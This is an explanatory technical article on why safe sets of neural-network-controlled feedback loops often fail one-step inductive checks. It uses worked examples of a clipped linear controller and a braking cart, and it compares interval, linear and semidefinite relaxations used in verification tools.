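# Why safe sets fail to be inductive when neural-network controllers are checked one step at a time

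## Safe, inductive and provably inductive sets

A feedback controller reads the state of a physical system at regular intervals and chooses an input, such as a braking force or a steering angle. In many recent designs, a trained neural network makes this choice instead of an engineer's formula. Putting such a controller into a vehicle requires not only good test results but also a proof that the system stays out of certain forbidden states. Formal verification produces such proofs, and induction over time is one of its standard tools. The engineer picks a set of states, shows that the system starts inside it, and shows that one step from anywhere in the set leads back into the set. Checking a single step therefore proves that the system never leaves the set, but this check can fail even when the controller is safe.

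### The closed loop and the safety question

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The plant, which is the system under control, has a state xₜ made up of one or more real numbers, and its next state depends on the present state and the control input: xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, uₜ). The controller is a function π that picks the input, uₜ = π(xₜ). Substituting one into the other gives the closed loop, a single map from the current state to the next:

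xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), where f(x) = g(x, π(x)).

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification program, starts from the same equation with f and g swapped. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) calls systems of this kind "neural feedback loops". The controller has no memory, so x contains everything that persists from one step to the next.

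The controllers are feed-forward networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute ReLU(y) = max(0, y). Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU to every coordinate. The output layer usually omits the ReLU so that the control input can be negative. Each unit either passes its input through unchanged (active) or outputs zero (inactive), so π is piecewise linear. It divides the state space into regions and equals a linear function plus a constant on each. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which makes exact analysis computationally demanding.

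The safe set, written Safe, contains the states that the safety property allows, and the set Init contains the states in which a run may begin. A state is reachable if some run from Init arrives at it after finitely many steps. The loop is safe when every reachable state lies in Safe.

Much of the literature answers a bounded form of this question. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) checks whether the trajectories avoid the unsafe region for t = 1, …, T. That is enough for a parking manoeuvre, which ends, but not for a cruise controller, which may still be running at step T + 1. Raising T does not help for long, because a verifier normally computes a set somewhat larger than the true one at each step and feeds it into the next, so the error accumulates (the "wrapping effect"). *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled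 Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) notes that the bounds become overly conservative over long horizons. Proving safety for unlimited time therefore requires a different kind of argument.

### Two meanings of "never leaves"

The claim that a loop never leaves a set S can mean two things. It can mean that no run from Init ever takes the state outside S. Membership of S is then an *invariant property*, one that holds in every reachable state. It can also mean that from any state in S, reachable from Init or not, the next state is in S again. Then S is an *inductive set*. If f(S) is the image of S, the set of all successors of states in S, this condition is f(S) ⊆ S. The definition needs only one step because the successor is also in S, so the same condition applies to it.

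Control theorists call an inductive set positively invariant, or forward invariant. In computer science, "invariant" means something weaker, which causes some confusion between the two literatures. A set is *controlled* invariant if, from each of its states, some admissible input can keep the constraints satisfied for all time. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest such set from inside and outside. Here π is fixed, so there is no input left to choose.

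*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) illustrates the difference with a counter. An integer s starts at 0 and goes up by one at each step, except that 3 goes back to 0. The reachable states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and they form an inductive set. The property s ≠ 7 is invariant because no run gets past 3, but it is not inductive, because the state 6 satisfies it and the successor of 6 is 7. The state 6 is a *counterexample to induction*, meaning a state inside the candidate set whose successor lies outside it. It does not indicate a fault in the counter, because the one-step condition covers all integers other than 7, including those, like 6, that no run visits.

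The converse also fails. The integers from 5 upwards form an inductive set for this counter, but no run from 0 enters it. An inductive set gives information about a run only if the run enters the set.

### The induction rule

To prove a loop safe for all time, it suffices to find a set I with

- Init ⊆ I,
- f(I) ⊆ I,
- I ⊆ Safe.

Every run starts in I by the first condition, and every step from a state in I ends in I by the second condition, so every reachable state lies in I. Every state in I is safe by the third condition, so every reachable state is safe.

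Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, an account of an algorithm for checking hardware designs, uses the traditional names for the first two conditions, initiation and consecution. The obvious first candidate for I is Safe itself, which makes the third condition trivial. If Safe is not inductive, the proof needs *strengthening*: replacing the safety property by a smaller set that implies it and is inductive. Bradley's example has two variables that both start at 1. Each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x, and the property to prove is y ≥ 1. The property holds in every run, yet the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it and leads to y = 0. Adding the requirement x ≥ 0 excludes that state, and the two inequalities together are inductive. (A different remedy, k-induction, keeps the property as it is and assumes k consecutive safe states instead of one.)

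In principle, the rule can prove any safe loop safe. If a loop is safe, the set R of all reachable states meets the three conditions: it contains Init, every successor of a reachable state is reachable, and safety means R ⊆ Safe. The set W of all states from which the run stays in Safe forever also meets them. Every usable I satisfies R ⊆ I ⊆ W, so a larger gap between R and W leaves more freedom in choosing I. But nobody can compute R or W exactly in general. For sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, exact reachability is even undecidable, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) recall in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. In practice, I is therefore a simple shape, such as a box or a polytope, that someone proposes and a program checks.

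### From the true image to the computed one

Two of the three conditions compare known shapes and are usually easy to check. The remaining condition, f(I) ⊆ I, is harder because it involves the network. Zhou and Tripakis tried to check it as a whole with Z3, a general solver for logical formulas over numbers. In one of their case studies, nine networks, the largest with 2 × 1024 neurons, steer a point around a plane. According to their presentation slides, Z3 took about 40, 297 and 3,002 seconds on three of the networks and reached the one-hour limit on the other six. Their own method, which first computes bounds on the network's outputs and gives the solver only those bounds, took at most 5.23 seconds.

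Nearly all practical verifiers use bounds of this sort. They compute a *one-step over-approximation* F(S) instead of the true image f(S). This set always contains the true image, so F(S) ⊇ f(S), and is usually larger. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, F(S) is a box with certified lower and upper limits for each coordinate of the next state.

If F(S) ⊆ S, then f(S) ⊆ F(S) ⊆ S, and S is inductive. A set that passes this test is *provably inductive*. The test is sufficient but not necessary, because F(S) may extend outside S while f(S) does not. Suppose S = [−1, 1] and the true image is [−0.9, 0.9]. The distance between the true image and the boundary of S is the *margin*, here 0.1, and the proof succeeds only if the analysis error does not exceed it. A verifier whose limits are 0.05 too wide on each side computes [−0.95, 0.95], and the proof succeeds. With limits 0.15 too wide, it computes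 [−1.05, 1.05], and the proof fails. S is inductive in both cases, since that depends only on the loop, but it is provably inductive only with the tighter limits.

In the failed attempt, the verifier reports that the state may leave S and reach a value as high as 1.05. This is a *spurious counterexample*, a reported exit that the true closed loop never makes from any state in S. By contrast, the counter's step from 6 to 7 is a true step of the system, but it starts from a state that no run visits.

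In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) prove for continuous-time systems that their test is sufficient for a box to be forward invariant. If the bounds are the tightest possible interval for each coordinate, the test is also necessary, and therefore exact. The discrete-time case is similar and easier. When S is a box, the smallest box around f(S) fits into S exactly when f(S) does, so enclosing the image in a box keeps the test exact unless the computed bounds are wider than necessary.

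One way to get tighter limits is to split S into *cells*, which the verifier analyses separately. If the cells C₁, …, Cₙ cover S and F(Cᵢ) ⊆ S for every i, then S is inductive. Each cell's image must lie in S but need not lie in the cell itself. The program that Li and colleagues describe can process tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its time budget runs out before it finds a proof or a concrete violation.

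The verifier of Kresse and colleagues can find a provably inductive set without anyone having to guess one. It starts from Init and computes enclosures X₀, X₁, X₂, … of the states that the loop can occupy at each step. If Xₖ₊₁ ⊆ Xₖ, then Xₖ is provably inductive, and since the verifier has also checked the states reached before step k, the loop is safe forever. Xₖ does not have to contain Init; it only has to contain the state of every run at step k.

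The same paper contains a failure that is hard to interpret. One of its controllers, for a simulated car, did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability analysis reported a possible violation after three time steps. The controller assigns one fixed action to each of many small boxes of states, and changing the action in 39 of these boxes was enough to obtain a certificate. The sampled runs had almost never visited several of the repaired regions, and Kresse and colleagues leave open whether rare real failures lay there or the analysis was too coarse. This analysis computed forward from Init, but a one-step check of a given set has the same ambiguity.

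The check F(S) ⊆ S can fail for a safe loop for three reasons. The set S may not be inductive, in which case even a verifier that computed f(S) exactly would fail. S may be inductive, but the error in F(S) may be larger than the margin. Or the trained network may behave irregularly near the edge of S, where it may have had little training data, and either send a few unreachable states out of the set or leave a margin too thin for any practical analysis.

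### Two loops with explicit numbers

Loop A has a single state variable. Writing x′ for the next state,

x′ = 1.2x + π(x), where π(x) is −0.7x clipped to the interval [−0.5, 0.5].

Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent at each step. The controller pushes it back towards zero, but its force is clipped once |x| exceeds 5/7, about 0.714. The closed loop is f(x) = 0.5x for |x| ≤ 5/7, f(x) = 1.2x − 0.5 for x > 5/7, and f(x) = 1.2x + 0.5 for x < −5/7. Runs start in Init = [−1.5, 1.5]. The candidate sets are the intervals [−c, c], and initiation requires c ≥ 1.5. If the safety property is |x| ≤ c with the same c, the third condition holds automatically and only consecution needs checking.

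Two ReLUs in one hidden layer reproduce this controller:

π(x) = ReLU(0.5 − 0.7x) − ReLU(−0.5 − 0.7x) − 0.5.

At x = 0 the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0. At x = 1 both units are inactive, so the output is −0.5. At x = −1 the output is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Loop B is a cart that brakes in front of a wall. Its state consists of a position p and a speed v between 0 and 1, and one step lasts 0.1 units of time:

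p′ = p + 0.1v, v′ = v + 0.1u, with u = −min(1, 10v).

The input u is the acceleration. The cart brakes at full strength while v is at least 0.1 and more gently below that, so it stops without rolling backwards. Substituting u into the second equation gives v′ = max(0, v − 0.1), so the speed stays between 0 and 1. Every run starts at p = 0 and can have any initial speed in that range. The wall is at p = 1, so the safe set consists of the states with p ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1.

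For this controller one ReLU is enough:

u = ReLU(1 − 10v) − 1.

The output is 0 at v = 0 and −0.5 at v = 0.05. For v ≥ 0.1, the unit is inactive and the output stays at −1. Both formulas equal the original control laws exactly, so any error in verifying either loop comes from the verifier's bounds.

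## Safety properties that are not inductive even under exact analysis

Even a verifier that could compute the image f(S) of any set S without error would fail to prove loop B safe with the safe set itself as the candidate. The state (p, v) = (1, 0.5) is safe because the cart is at the wall but not past it. One step later, the cart's position is 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, which is unsafe. The state is therefore a counterexample to induction, so the safe set is not inductive.

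A more precise analysis cannot fix this, because the loop really does step from (1, 0.5) to (1.05, 0.4), which is outside the set. Any over-approximation of the image also contains that successor. Splitting the set into smaller cells does not help either, because the image of whichever cell contains (1, 0.5) still contains (1.05, 0.4).

A good verifier can prove that a set is not inductive. Zhou and Tripakis's program stops and reports this if its output bounds show that every state in some cell leaves the candidate set in one step. In loop B, the cell with p between 0.99 and 1 and v between 0.5 and 0.6 would be enough, since every state in it moves to a position of at least 1.04. Without such a test, a program could keep splitting cells forever.

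### How far the cart travels

Loop B is nevertheless safe. The cart loses 0.1 of its speed at each step, so a cart that starts at full speed travels

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55.

A slower start gives a shorter distance, so no run ever passes p = 0.55.

The same sum gives the stopping distance d(v) from other speeds. If v = n/10 for a whole number n, the cart moves n more times, and

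d(v) = 0.01 × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = n(n + 1)/200 = v²/2 + v/20.

Between these speeds, d interpolates linearly. At v = 0.5 the stopping distance is 0.15, so a cart at (1, 0.5) stops at 1.15.

The sum p + d(v) is the position where the cart will stop. It stays constant because each step increases p by exactly as much as it reduces the remaining stopping distance, d(v). The sum is at most 0.55 in every reachable state but 1.15 at (1, 0.5), so no run from Init reaches that state.

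### The largest inductive subset

Let M be the set of states whose whole future is safe:

M = {x : x, f(x), f(f(x)), … all lie in Safe}.

M, the set of states whose whole future is safe, is the set W from the discussion of the induction rule. It is inductive because if the whole future of x is safe, so is the whole future of f(x). It is also the largest inductive subset of Safe. A run that starts in any inductive subset S of Safe stays in S, and therefore in Safe, so S is contained in M.

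It follows that the safe set is inductive only if it equals M. If Safe is inductive, it is one of its own inductive subsets, so M contains it. If even one safe state can eventually reach an unsafe state, the one-step check fails somewhere in the set.

For loop B, M consists of the safe states with p + d(v) ≤ 1. At v = 0.5 the limit is p = 0.85. Removing only the states that exit in one step would not produce M, because some states exit later. For example, (0.9, 0.5) leads to (0.95, 0.4), then (0.99, 0.3), and exits on the third step at (1.02, 0.2). In the square 0 ≤ p, v ≤ 1, the states that exit in one step fill 5 per cent of the area, while those that exit eventually fill about 19 per cent.

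One can construct M by removing the states with an unsafe successor, then the states whose successor was just removed, and so on. In loop B this ends after ten rounds, because the cart moves at most ten times before it stops (k-induction will use this limit). In loop A it may never end. If the safety property there is |x| ≤ 3, the state x = 3 moves to 1.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.1, so this safe set is not inductive either. At x = 2.5 the growth of 0.2 × 2.5 equals the strongest available control, 0.5, and beyond that point the growth is larger. M is therefore [−2.5, 2.5]. Successive rounds cut the upper limit from 3 to 2.917, then to 2.847, and so on towards 2.5 without reaching it. Loop A has no velocity for the property to omit. Its safe set is not inductive because the controller is too weak to hold every state that the property allows.

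*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) writes a strengthened property as F ∧ P, where P is the original property. In loop B, the weakest F that works is p + d(v) ≤ 1, but simpler choices such as p + v ≤ 1 also work.

All this assumes that the loop is safe, meaning that Init lies inside M. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a loop whose unsafe paths begin with two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the operating range of the collision-avoidance system, and end in a near collision. The safety property is not invariant for that loop, so no smaller set can be used to prove it.

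### Position without velocity

In loop B, the equation for the next position, p′ = p + 0.1v, does not contain the control input, so a cart at (1, 0.5) passes the wall whatever the controller does. The property p ≤ 1 is therefore not inductive for any controller of this cart. The safe set limits the speed to 1 at every position, but the limit would need to decrease as the cart gets closer to the wall.

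Real safety requirements often have this form. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, verify networks for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The requirement is that the gap between the cars stays positive. Writing p for the gap, v for the relative speed and B for the strongest braking, their inductive set also demands

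2Bp ≥ v².

For an approaching car, this means that the gap is at least v²/(2B), the distance an emergency stop takes. The experiments use B = 100, so at a closing speed of 40 the stop takes a distance of 8. If the gap is only 5, the cars have not collided yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. "No collision" is therefore not inductive for any network in this loop.

The same term appears in aviation. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) studies ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The proof starts from a smaller region that also depends on the aircraft's vertical speed and the current advice. If an aircraft descending at 50 feet per second is advised to climb, it sinks another 155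 feet before it levels off, at the assumed acceleration of a quarter of gravity. Another aircraft under the lowest part of its path must therefore be at least 255 feet below the descending aircraft's current height, rather than 100.

In continuous time, the corresponding test checks the boundary of the set. Suppose the state follows ẋ = w(x) and solutions exist and are unique. By Nagumo's theorem, as presented in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* (Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer, 2015), a closed set S is positively invariant exactly when, at every boundary point x, the ratio dist(S, x + λw(x))/λ has lower limit 0 as λ shrinks to 0 from above. Here dist is the distance to the nearest point of S. Informally, the motion must not point out of the set. For a cart with ṗ = v and v̇ = u, a short move from a boundary point with p = 1 and 0 < v < 1 ends λv beyond the wall,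 so the ratio is v, which is not 0, and the condition fails for every input u. Under constant full braking, u = −1, p + v²/2 does not change, so a cart on the curve p + v²/2 = 1 moves along it without crossing it. Checking the boundary is enough in continuous time because a continuous path cannot leave a closed set without passing through its boundary. In discrete time the state can jump across the boundary, as the cart does from (0.96, 0.5) to p = 1.01, so the one-step check has to cover the interior too.

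### Delay and memory

A delayed action causes the same problem as a velocity missing from the state. In the model of Jeannin and colleagues, a pilot may take up to five seconds to follow a first piece of advice and up to three seconds to follow a strengthened one. Until then, the aircraft may accelerate the wrong way. Five seconds of acceleration at half of gravity changes its vertical speed by about 80 feet per second and puts it about 200 feet from where its original speed would have taken it. Two encounters with identical positions and speeds can therefore end differently, depending on how much of the delay is left. Jeannin and colleagues add a clock to the state to track the remaining delay, and the limits of their safe region depend on it.

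Some controllers also read past measurements. Those measurements then become state variables, and the safe set allows combinations of them that no run could have produced. Loop B shows this when one writes it with two consecutive positions instead of a position and a speed:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + max(0, pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − 0.01).

If the safety property requires only that both positions be at most 1, it admits the pair (0, 1). The cart could reach that pair only by covering the whole distance to the wall in one step, at ten times its top speed. The one-step check still includes the pair, and the next position is 1.99, which exceeds the limit of 1.

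Aurora is a neural network that sets the rate at which a computer sends data. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes its input as a sliding window over past statistics. According to *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023), the window holds three statistics for each of the last ten time steps. Each step drops the oldest entry of each statistic and adds a new one, so 27 of the 30 numbers carry over. In a real run, each number reflects what Aurora and the computer network did at the time. If a property restricts only a few of these numbers, an inductive proof must also cover histories that Aurora's own decisions would never have created.

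### Aircraft networks and unavoidable collisions

Aircraft collision avoidance is a documented example with learned controllers. Suppose one aircraft is climbing at 100 feet per second, another is flying level 150 feet above it, and the two will stay within 500 feet horizontally for the next second. This is not yet a near mid-air collision. Even if the lower aircraft accelerates downward at half of gravity, the usual limit in the model of Jeannin and colleagues, it rises 92 feet in that second, leaving a vertical gap of 58 feet. No advice from a network can prevent this near collision, so the absence of a near collision is not an inductive property.

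Researchers therefore work with a stronger requirement. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes it as "safeability". From a safeable state, the system must never give advice that leads to a state where no safe advice remains. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* classifies states using a similar idea. Its worst class, "fail", contains states in which a collision has already happened or is unavoidable. In "critical" states, the aircraft can avoid a collision only if the system chooses the right action now.

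The choice of network matters in the critical states. No controller's M can contain a state from which a collision is unavoidable, but a particular network's M also excludes states from which a collision is avoidable but the network fails to avoid it. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) examined nine networks that they had trained to imitate a simplified avoidance policy. They searched for states in which a network gave unsafeable advice although safeable advice existed, and found such a case in 3,957 of 42,032 queries (about 9.4 per cent).

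Coarse analysis does not seem to explain these cases. The verifier was exact for the networks, but Julian and colleagues replaced the regions' curved boundaries with straight segments. When they varied how fine this approximation was and which side it erred on, they found 1,476 counterexamples every time. However, the regions are defined using worst-case assumptions about the encounter, and the search did not check whether an aircraft could reach these states.

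Teuber and colleagues later checked eight networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, using the inductive set of Jeannin and colleagues as the starting region. They proved two networks safe and found unsafe advice from the other six. In one example, the aircraft has already been advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more when the network orders a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two proofs cover only encounters that start inside the inductive set, which is smaller than the set of all states in which the aircraft are still apart.

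### Safe states that no run visits

In a safe loop, the successor of a reachable state is always safe, so every counterexample to the induction of Safe is a state that no run visits, like the counter's state 6. Such states exist because of missing velocities, delays and impossible histories.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, study a controller that must keep a pendulum upright. The safety property requires the angle and angular velocity to stay below 90 degrees in magnitude, and runs start with both within 20 degrees of zero. They approximated a trained network with a simple linear program and found an inductive set for the program that is much smaller than the safe set. They presume that the safe states outside the inductive set can lead to a fall, although their method finds one inductive set of a particular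 shape, not necessarily the largest. In simulation, the network kept the pendulum inside the inductive set without ever being overruled.

Learning makes unvisited states more troublesome. The formula in loop B brakes in the same way at every position. A network that receives both p and v may learn this only where it has data, and runs from Init provide none beyond p = 0.55. Suppose that the network matches the formula up to that point but outputs 0, so that the cart coasts, from p = 0.7 onwards. From (0.8, 0.1), the original cart stops at 0.81. With the network it advances by 0.01 at each step and is past the wall after 21 steps. M has lost every state with p ≥ 0.7 and v > 0, yet all runs from Init are exactly the same as before, and no test that starts there can reveal the difference. (Irregular output close to the edge of a candidate set is a more local form of this problem.)

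The cruise-control experiments fit this explanation. About 3 per cent of the inputs to Teuber and colleagues' larger network led to unsafe actions. One crash resulted from a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, where an emergency stop would have used only 3.1 of that gap. They then trained the network further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs inside the regions where the verifier had found mistakes. After two such rounds, the only unsafe region left was a small one with gaps of at most 0.08. They did not compare this with the same amount of ordinary training, so part of the improvement may have come from training longer.

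The same researchers also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because it failed in certain unlikely gusts. Rare gusts have little effect on average performance, but a safety proof must cover every gust, however rare.

For networks trained only on a limited range of values, Teuber and colleagues restrict the proof to that range. They add a condition to the plant model that discards any run leaving the range. The existing safety proof remains valid because the condition only removes behaviour, and the network no longer has to act correctly on inputs outside the range. The guarantee covers only runs that stay within the range, so an engineer needs a separate reason, such as the car's top speed, to believe that the real system will stay within it.

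## Over-approximation error in the one-step image

Loop A maps the interval [−1, 1] into itself with a margin of 0.3. The map f is increasing, so its extreme values lie at the ends of the interval. Since f(1) = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, the true image is [−0.7, 0.7]. A verifier that uses plain interval arithmetic still fails to prove that [−1, 1] is inductive.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and adds two ranges by adding their lower ends and their upper ends. For x in [−1, 1], the term 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2] and the control π(x) lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the verifier computes a range of [−1.7, 1.7] for x′. The reported exit is a spurious counterexample, because reaching 1.7 would require x = 1 and a control of +0.5 at the same time, but the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1.

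Splitting [−1, 1] into two equal cells is not enough to prove the set inductive. On [0, 1], 1.2x lies in [0, 1.2] and the control lies in [−0.5, 0], so the upper limit on the next state is 1.2, which is outside the set. The proof succeeds with three equal cells. On [1/3, 1], the control is at most −0.7/3, or about −0.233, so the upper limit is 1.2 − 0.233 = 0.967. By symmetry, the lower limit for the left cell is −0.967, and the next state from the middle cell stays within ±0.633. In one dimension, the two extra cells add very little computation, but the number of cells needed grows quickly with the number of state variables.

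The excess in this example comes only from treating state and control separately. A verifier for a realistic loop can also lose precision when it relaxes each ReLU, linearises the plant, encloses the result in a simple shape or rounds its numbers.

### Bounding a single ReLU

Suppose a verifier knows that the input z of a unit lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output y equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0. Neither case causes any error. If l < 0 < u, the unit may be active or inactive, and the verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a region that contains it. The ReLU is convex, so its graph lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with the two obvious lower limits, this line gives a triangle:

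y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The largest error occurs at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the upper line allows values up to −ul/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, this is 0.5. Li and colleagues note that the tightness of the relaxation can depend on l and u, which they call the preactivation bounds. In a deep network, loose bounds after one layer therefore widen the triangles in the next.

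Many fast verifiers keep only one lower line per unit, y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1, because they can then carry a single linear bound through the whole network. A common rule sets α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. Interval arithmetic is the special case in which both lines are horizontal, as *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) points out.

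Both units of loop A's controller can switch on [−1, 1]. The input of the first, 0.5 − 0.7x, ranges from −0.2 to 1.2, and the input of the second, −0.5 − 0.7x, ranges from −1.2 to 0.2. The formula above gives the upper lines 0.6 − 0.6x and 0.1 − 0.1x. The rule for α selects the lower line 0.5 − 0.7x for the first unit and 0 for the second. Since π is the first output minus the second minus 0.5,

−0.1 − 0.6x ≤ π(x) ≤ 0.1 − 0.6x.

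The controller's graph lies between two parallel lines that are 0.2 apart.

### Keeping the state and the control together

A verifier can waste these bounds by turning them into numbers too early. Over [−1, 1] the two lines allow any control between −0.7 and 0.7, and adding this range to that of 1.2x gives [−1.9, 1.9], which is worse than the first attempt. If the verifier substitutes the lines into the plant equation first, it gets

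0.6x − 0.1 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.6x + 0.1,

and over [−1, 1] this gives [−0.7, 0.7]. That is the true image, from a single cell. The bounds on the network are the same in both calculations. In the successful one, x is still a variable when the controller's bounds meet the plant.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, argue against applying the extreme controls at every state, because no controller does that outside pathological cases. Their method, Reach-LP, keeps the linear bounds on the controller and uses a linear program to find the extreme next states. Zhou and Tripakis's solver receives only numerical limits on the network's output for each cell (a "bridge predicate"), so it has to recover the relation between state and control by splitting cells.

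Losing the relation between state and control matters most near the equilibrium, because it makes a stabilizing controller appear destabilizing. For |x| ≤ 0.714, the loop multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so the true image of [−c, c] is [−0.5c, 0.5c]. Interval arithmetic ignores the sign of the control and adds the magnitudes, 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, so the computed image is [−1.9c, 1.9c]. Without any controller, the factor would be only 1.2. A smaller set does not help, because both images shrink in proportion. A larger set does not help either, because above c = 0.714 the computed limit is 1.2c + 0.5, which always exceeds c. One-cell interval arithmetic therefore cannot prove that any interval [−c, c] is inductive for loop A.

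Splitting works because the control varies less over a narrow cell. With n equal cells and c ≤ 0.714, the computed limit is c(0.5 + 1.4/n), so three cells are enough no matter how small the set is. The term 1.4/n comes from the controller's slope of 0.7, and a steeper controller would need narrower cells.

Ignoring the relations between units also adds over-approximation error. The three-cell proof used the controller's exact range on each cell. If the verifier instead bounds each ReLU separately, it loses the constraint that both outputs depend on the same x. On [−1, −1/3] it then allows controls as low as 0.033, although the true minimum is 0.233, and the computed image reaches −1.167, so this cell fails. The right-hand cell still passes because the second unit is inactive there. With five cells, the lowest value in the computed image is −0.98 and the proof succeeds.

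Linear relaxation can also fail, when it uses the wrong lower line for a ReLU. In loop B the ReLU's input, 1 − 10v, ranges from −9 to 1 for speeds between 0 and 1. The rule for α selects the lower line 0, which gives u ≥ −1 and v′ ≥ v − 0.1. At v = 0 this bound allows a next speed of −0.1, so the cart appears to roll backwards. With α = 1 the bound becomes u ≥ −10v, which gives the correct lowest speed of 0. A verifier that optimises α, or keeps the whole triangle, proves this without splitting.

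Semidefinite methods go further and constrain the state and every unit jointly. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, describe a ReLU by the conditions

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y² = zy.

The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 describe a ReLU with input z and output y exactly, because the last one forces y to be either 0 or z. Further inequalities link pairs of units. The unit with the larger input has an output at least as large as the other's, and the outputs differ by no more than the inputs do. Hu and colleagues place the state, all the neurons and the constant 1 in one long vector. They then use a semidefinite program, an optimisation over symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, to search for weights such that the weighted sum of the constraints implies a bound on the next state. A clipped controller output can be included as two more layers of ReLUs. The result is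 still an over-approximation, because the best bound a weighted sum can prove may be looser than the true one.

Everett and colleagues compared the two approaches on a double integrator, which has a position and a speed, like loop B. Its controller was a network with two hidden layers of five units each. They defined the error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one.

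| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP, one cell | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP, one cell | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 | 19.35 |

These errors accumulated over several time steps, so they are much larger than the error of one step. Without splitting, Reach-SDP was about four times tighter than Reach-LP and took about thirty times as long. With 16 cells, Reach-LP was ten times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP and took half as long. Only unsplit Reach-LP failed to verify a five-step safety task. With ten hidden layers, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds. For small systems, the faster relaxation with more cells looks like the better choice. But the example has only two state variables, and halving every axis of an eight-dimensional set produces 256 cells.

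### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Current tools mostly avoid the early conversion to numbers. Li and colleagues describe a program that treats f(x, π(x)) as one chain of elementary operations and bounds it from end to end, so it needs no separate interface between network and plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) takes a related approach. It combines linear network bounds with Taylor models, which represent a set as a polynomial plus a small error interval, to obtain a linear enclosure of the next state.

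Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish such propagation methods from combinatorial ones, which encode the network and the plant as a single search problem. They describe combinatorial methods as more precise but say they require substantially more computation. Their encoding is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An on/off variable for each ReLU can represent the network exactly, so the main remaining error comes from the enclosure of a nonlinear plant. Their tool checks behavior over a fixed number of steps, but an inductive check needs the same kind of one-step bound.

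According to *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, existing methods often accept conservatism or additional assumptions to keep computation tractable. For proofs that look several steps ahead, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) bounds several steps at once, which avoids adding a new error at each step but requires more computation.

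### The plant, the shape and the rounding

Loops A and B have linear plants, so linearisation adds no error. A pendulum's equation contains sin θ, and if a verifier replaces it with θ for angles up to r, the error is at most r³/6. That is about 0.021 for r = 0.5 and 0.00017 for r = 0.1. The error shrinks much faster than the set does, so linearisation is mainly a problem for large sets and large cells.

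Harapanahalli and colleagues combine a nonlinear plant with a network through the plant's partial derivatives. Let Jₓ and Jᵤ be ranges for the derivatives with respect to the state and the control, and suppose that π(x) lies between Cx + d₁ and Cx + d₂ for every x in the box X. Apart from a constant term, their enclosure of the closed loop is

(Jₓ + JᵤC)·X + Jᵤ·[d₁, d₂].

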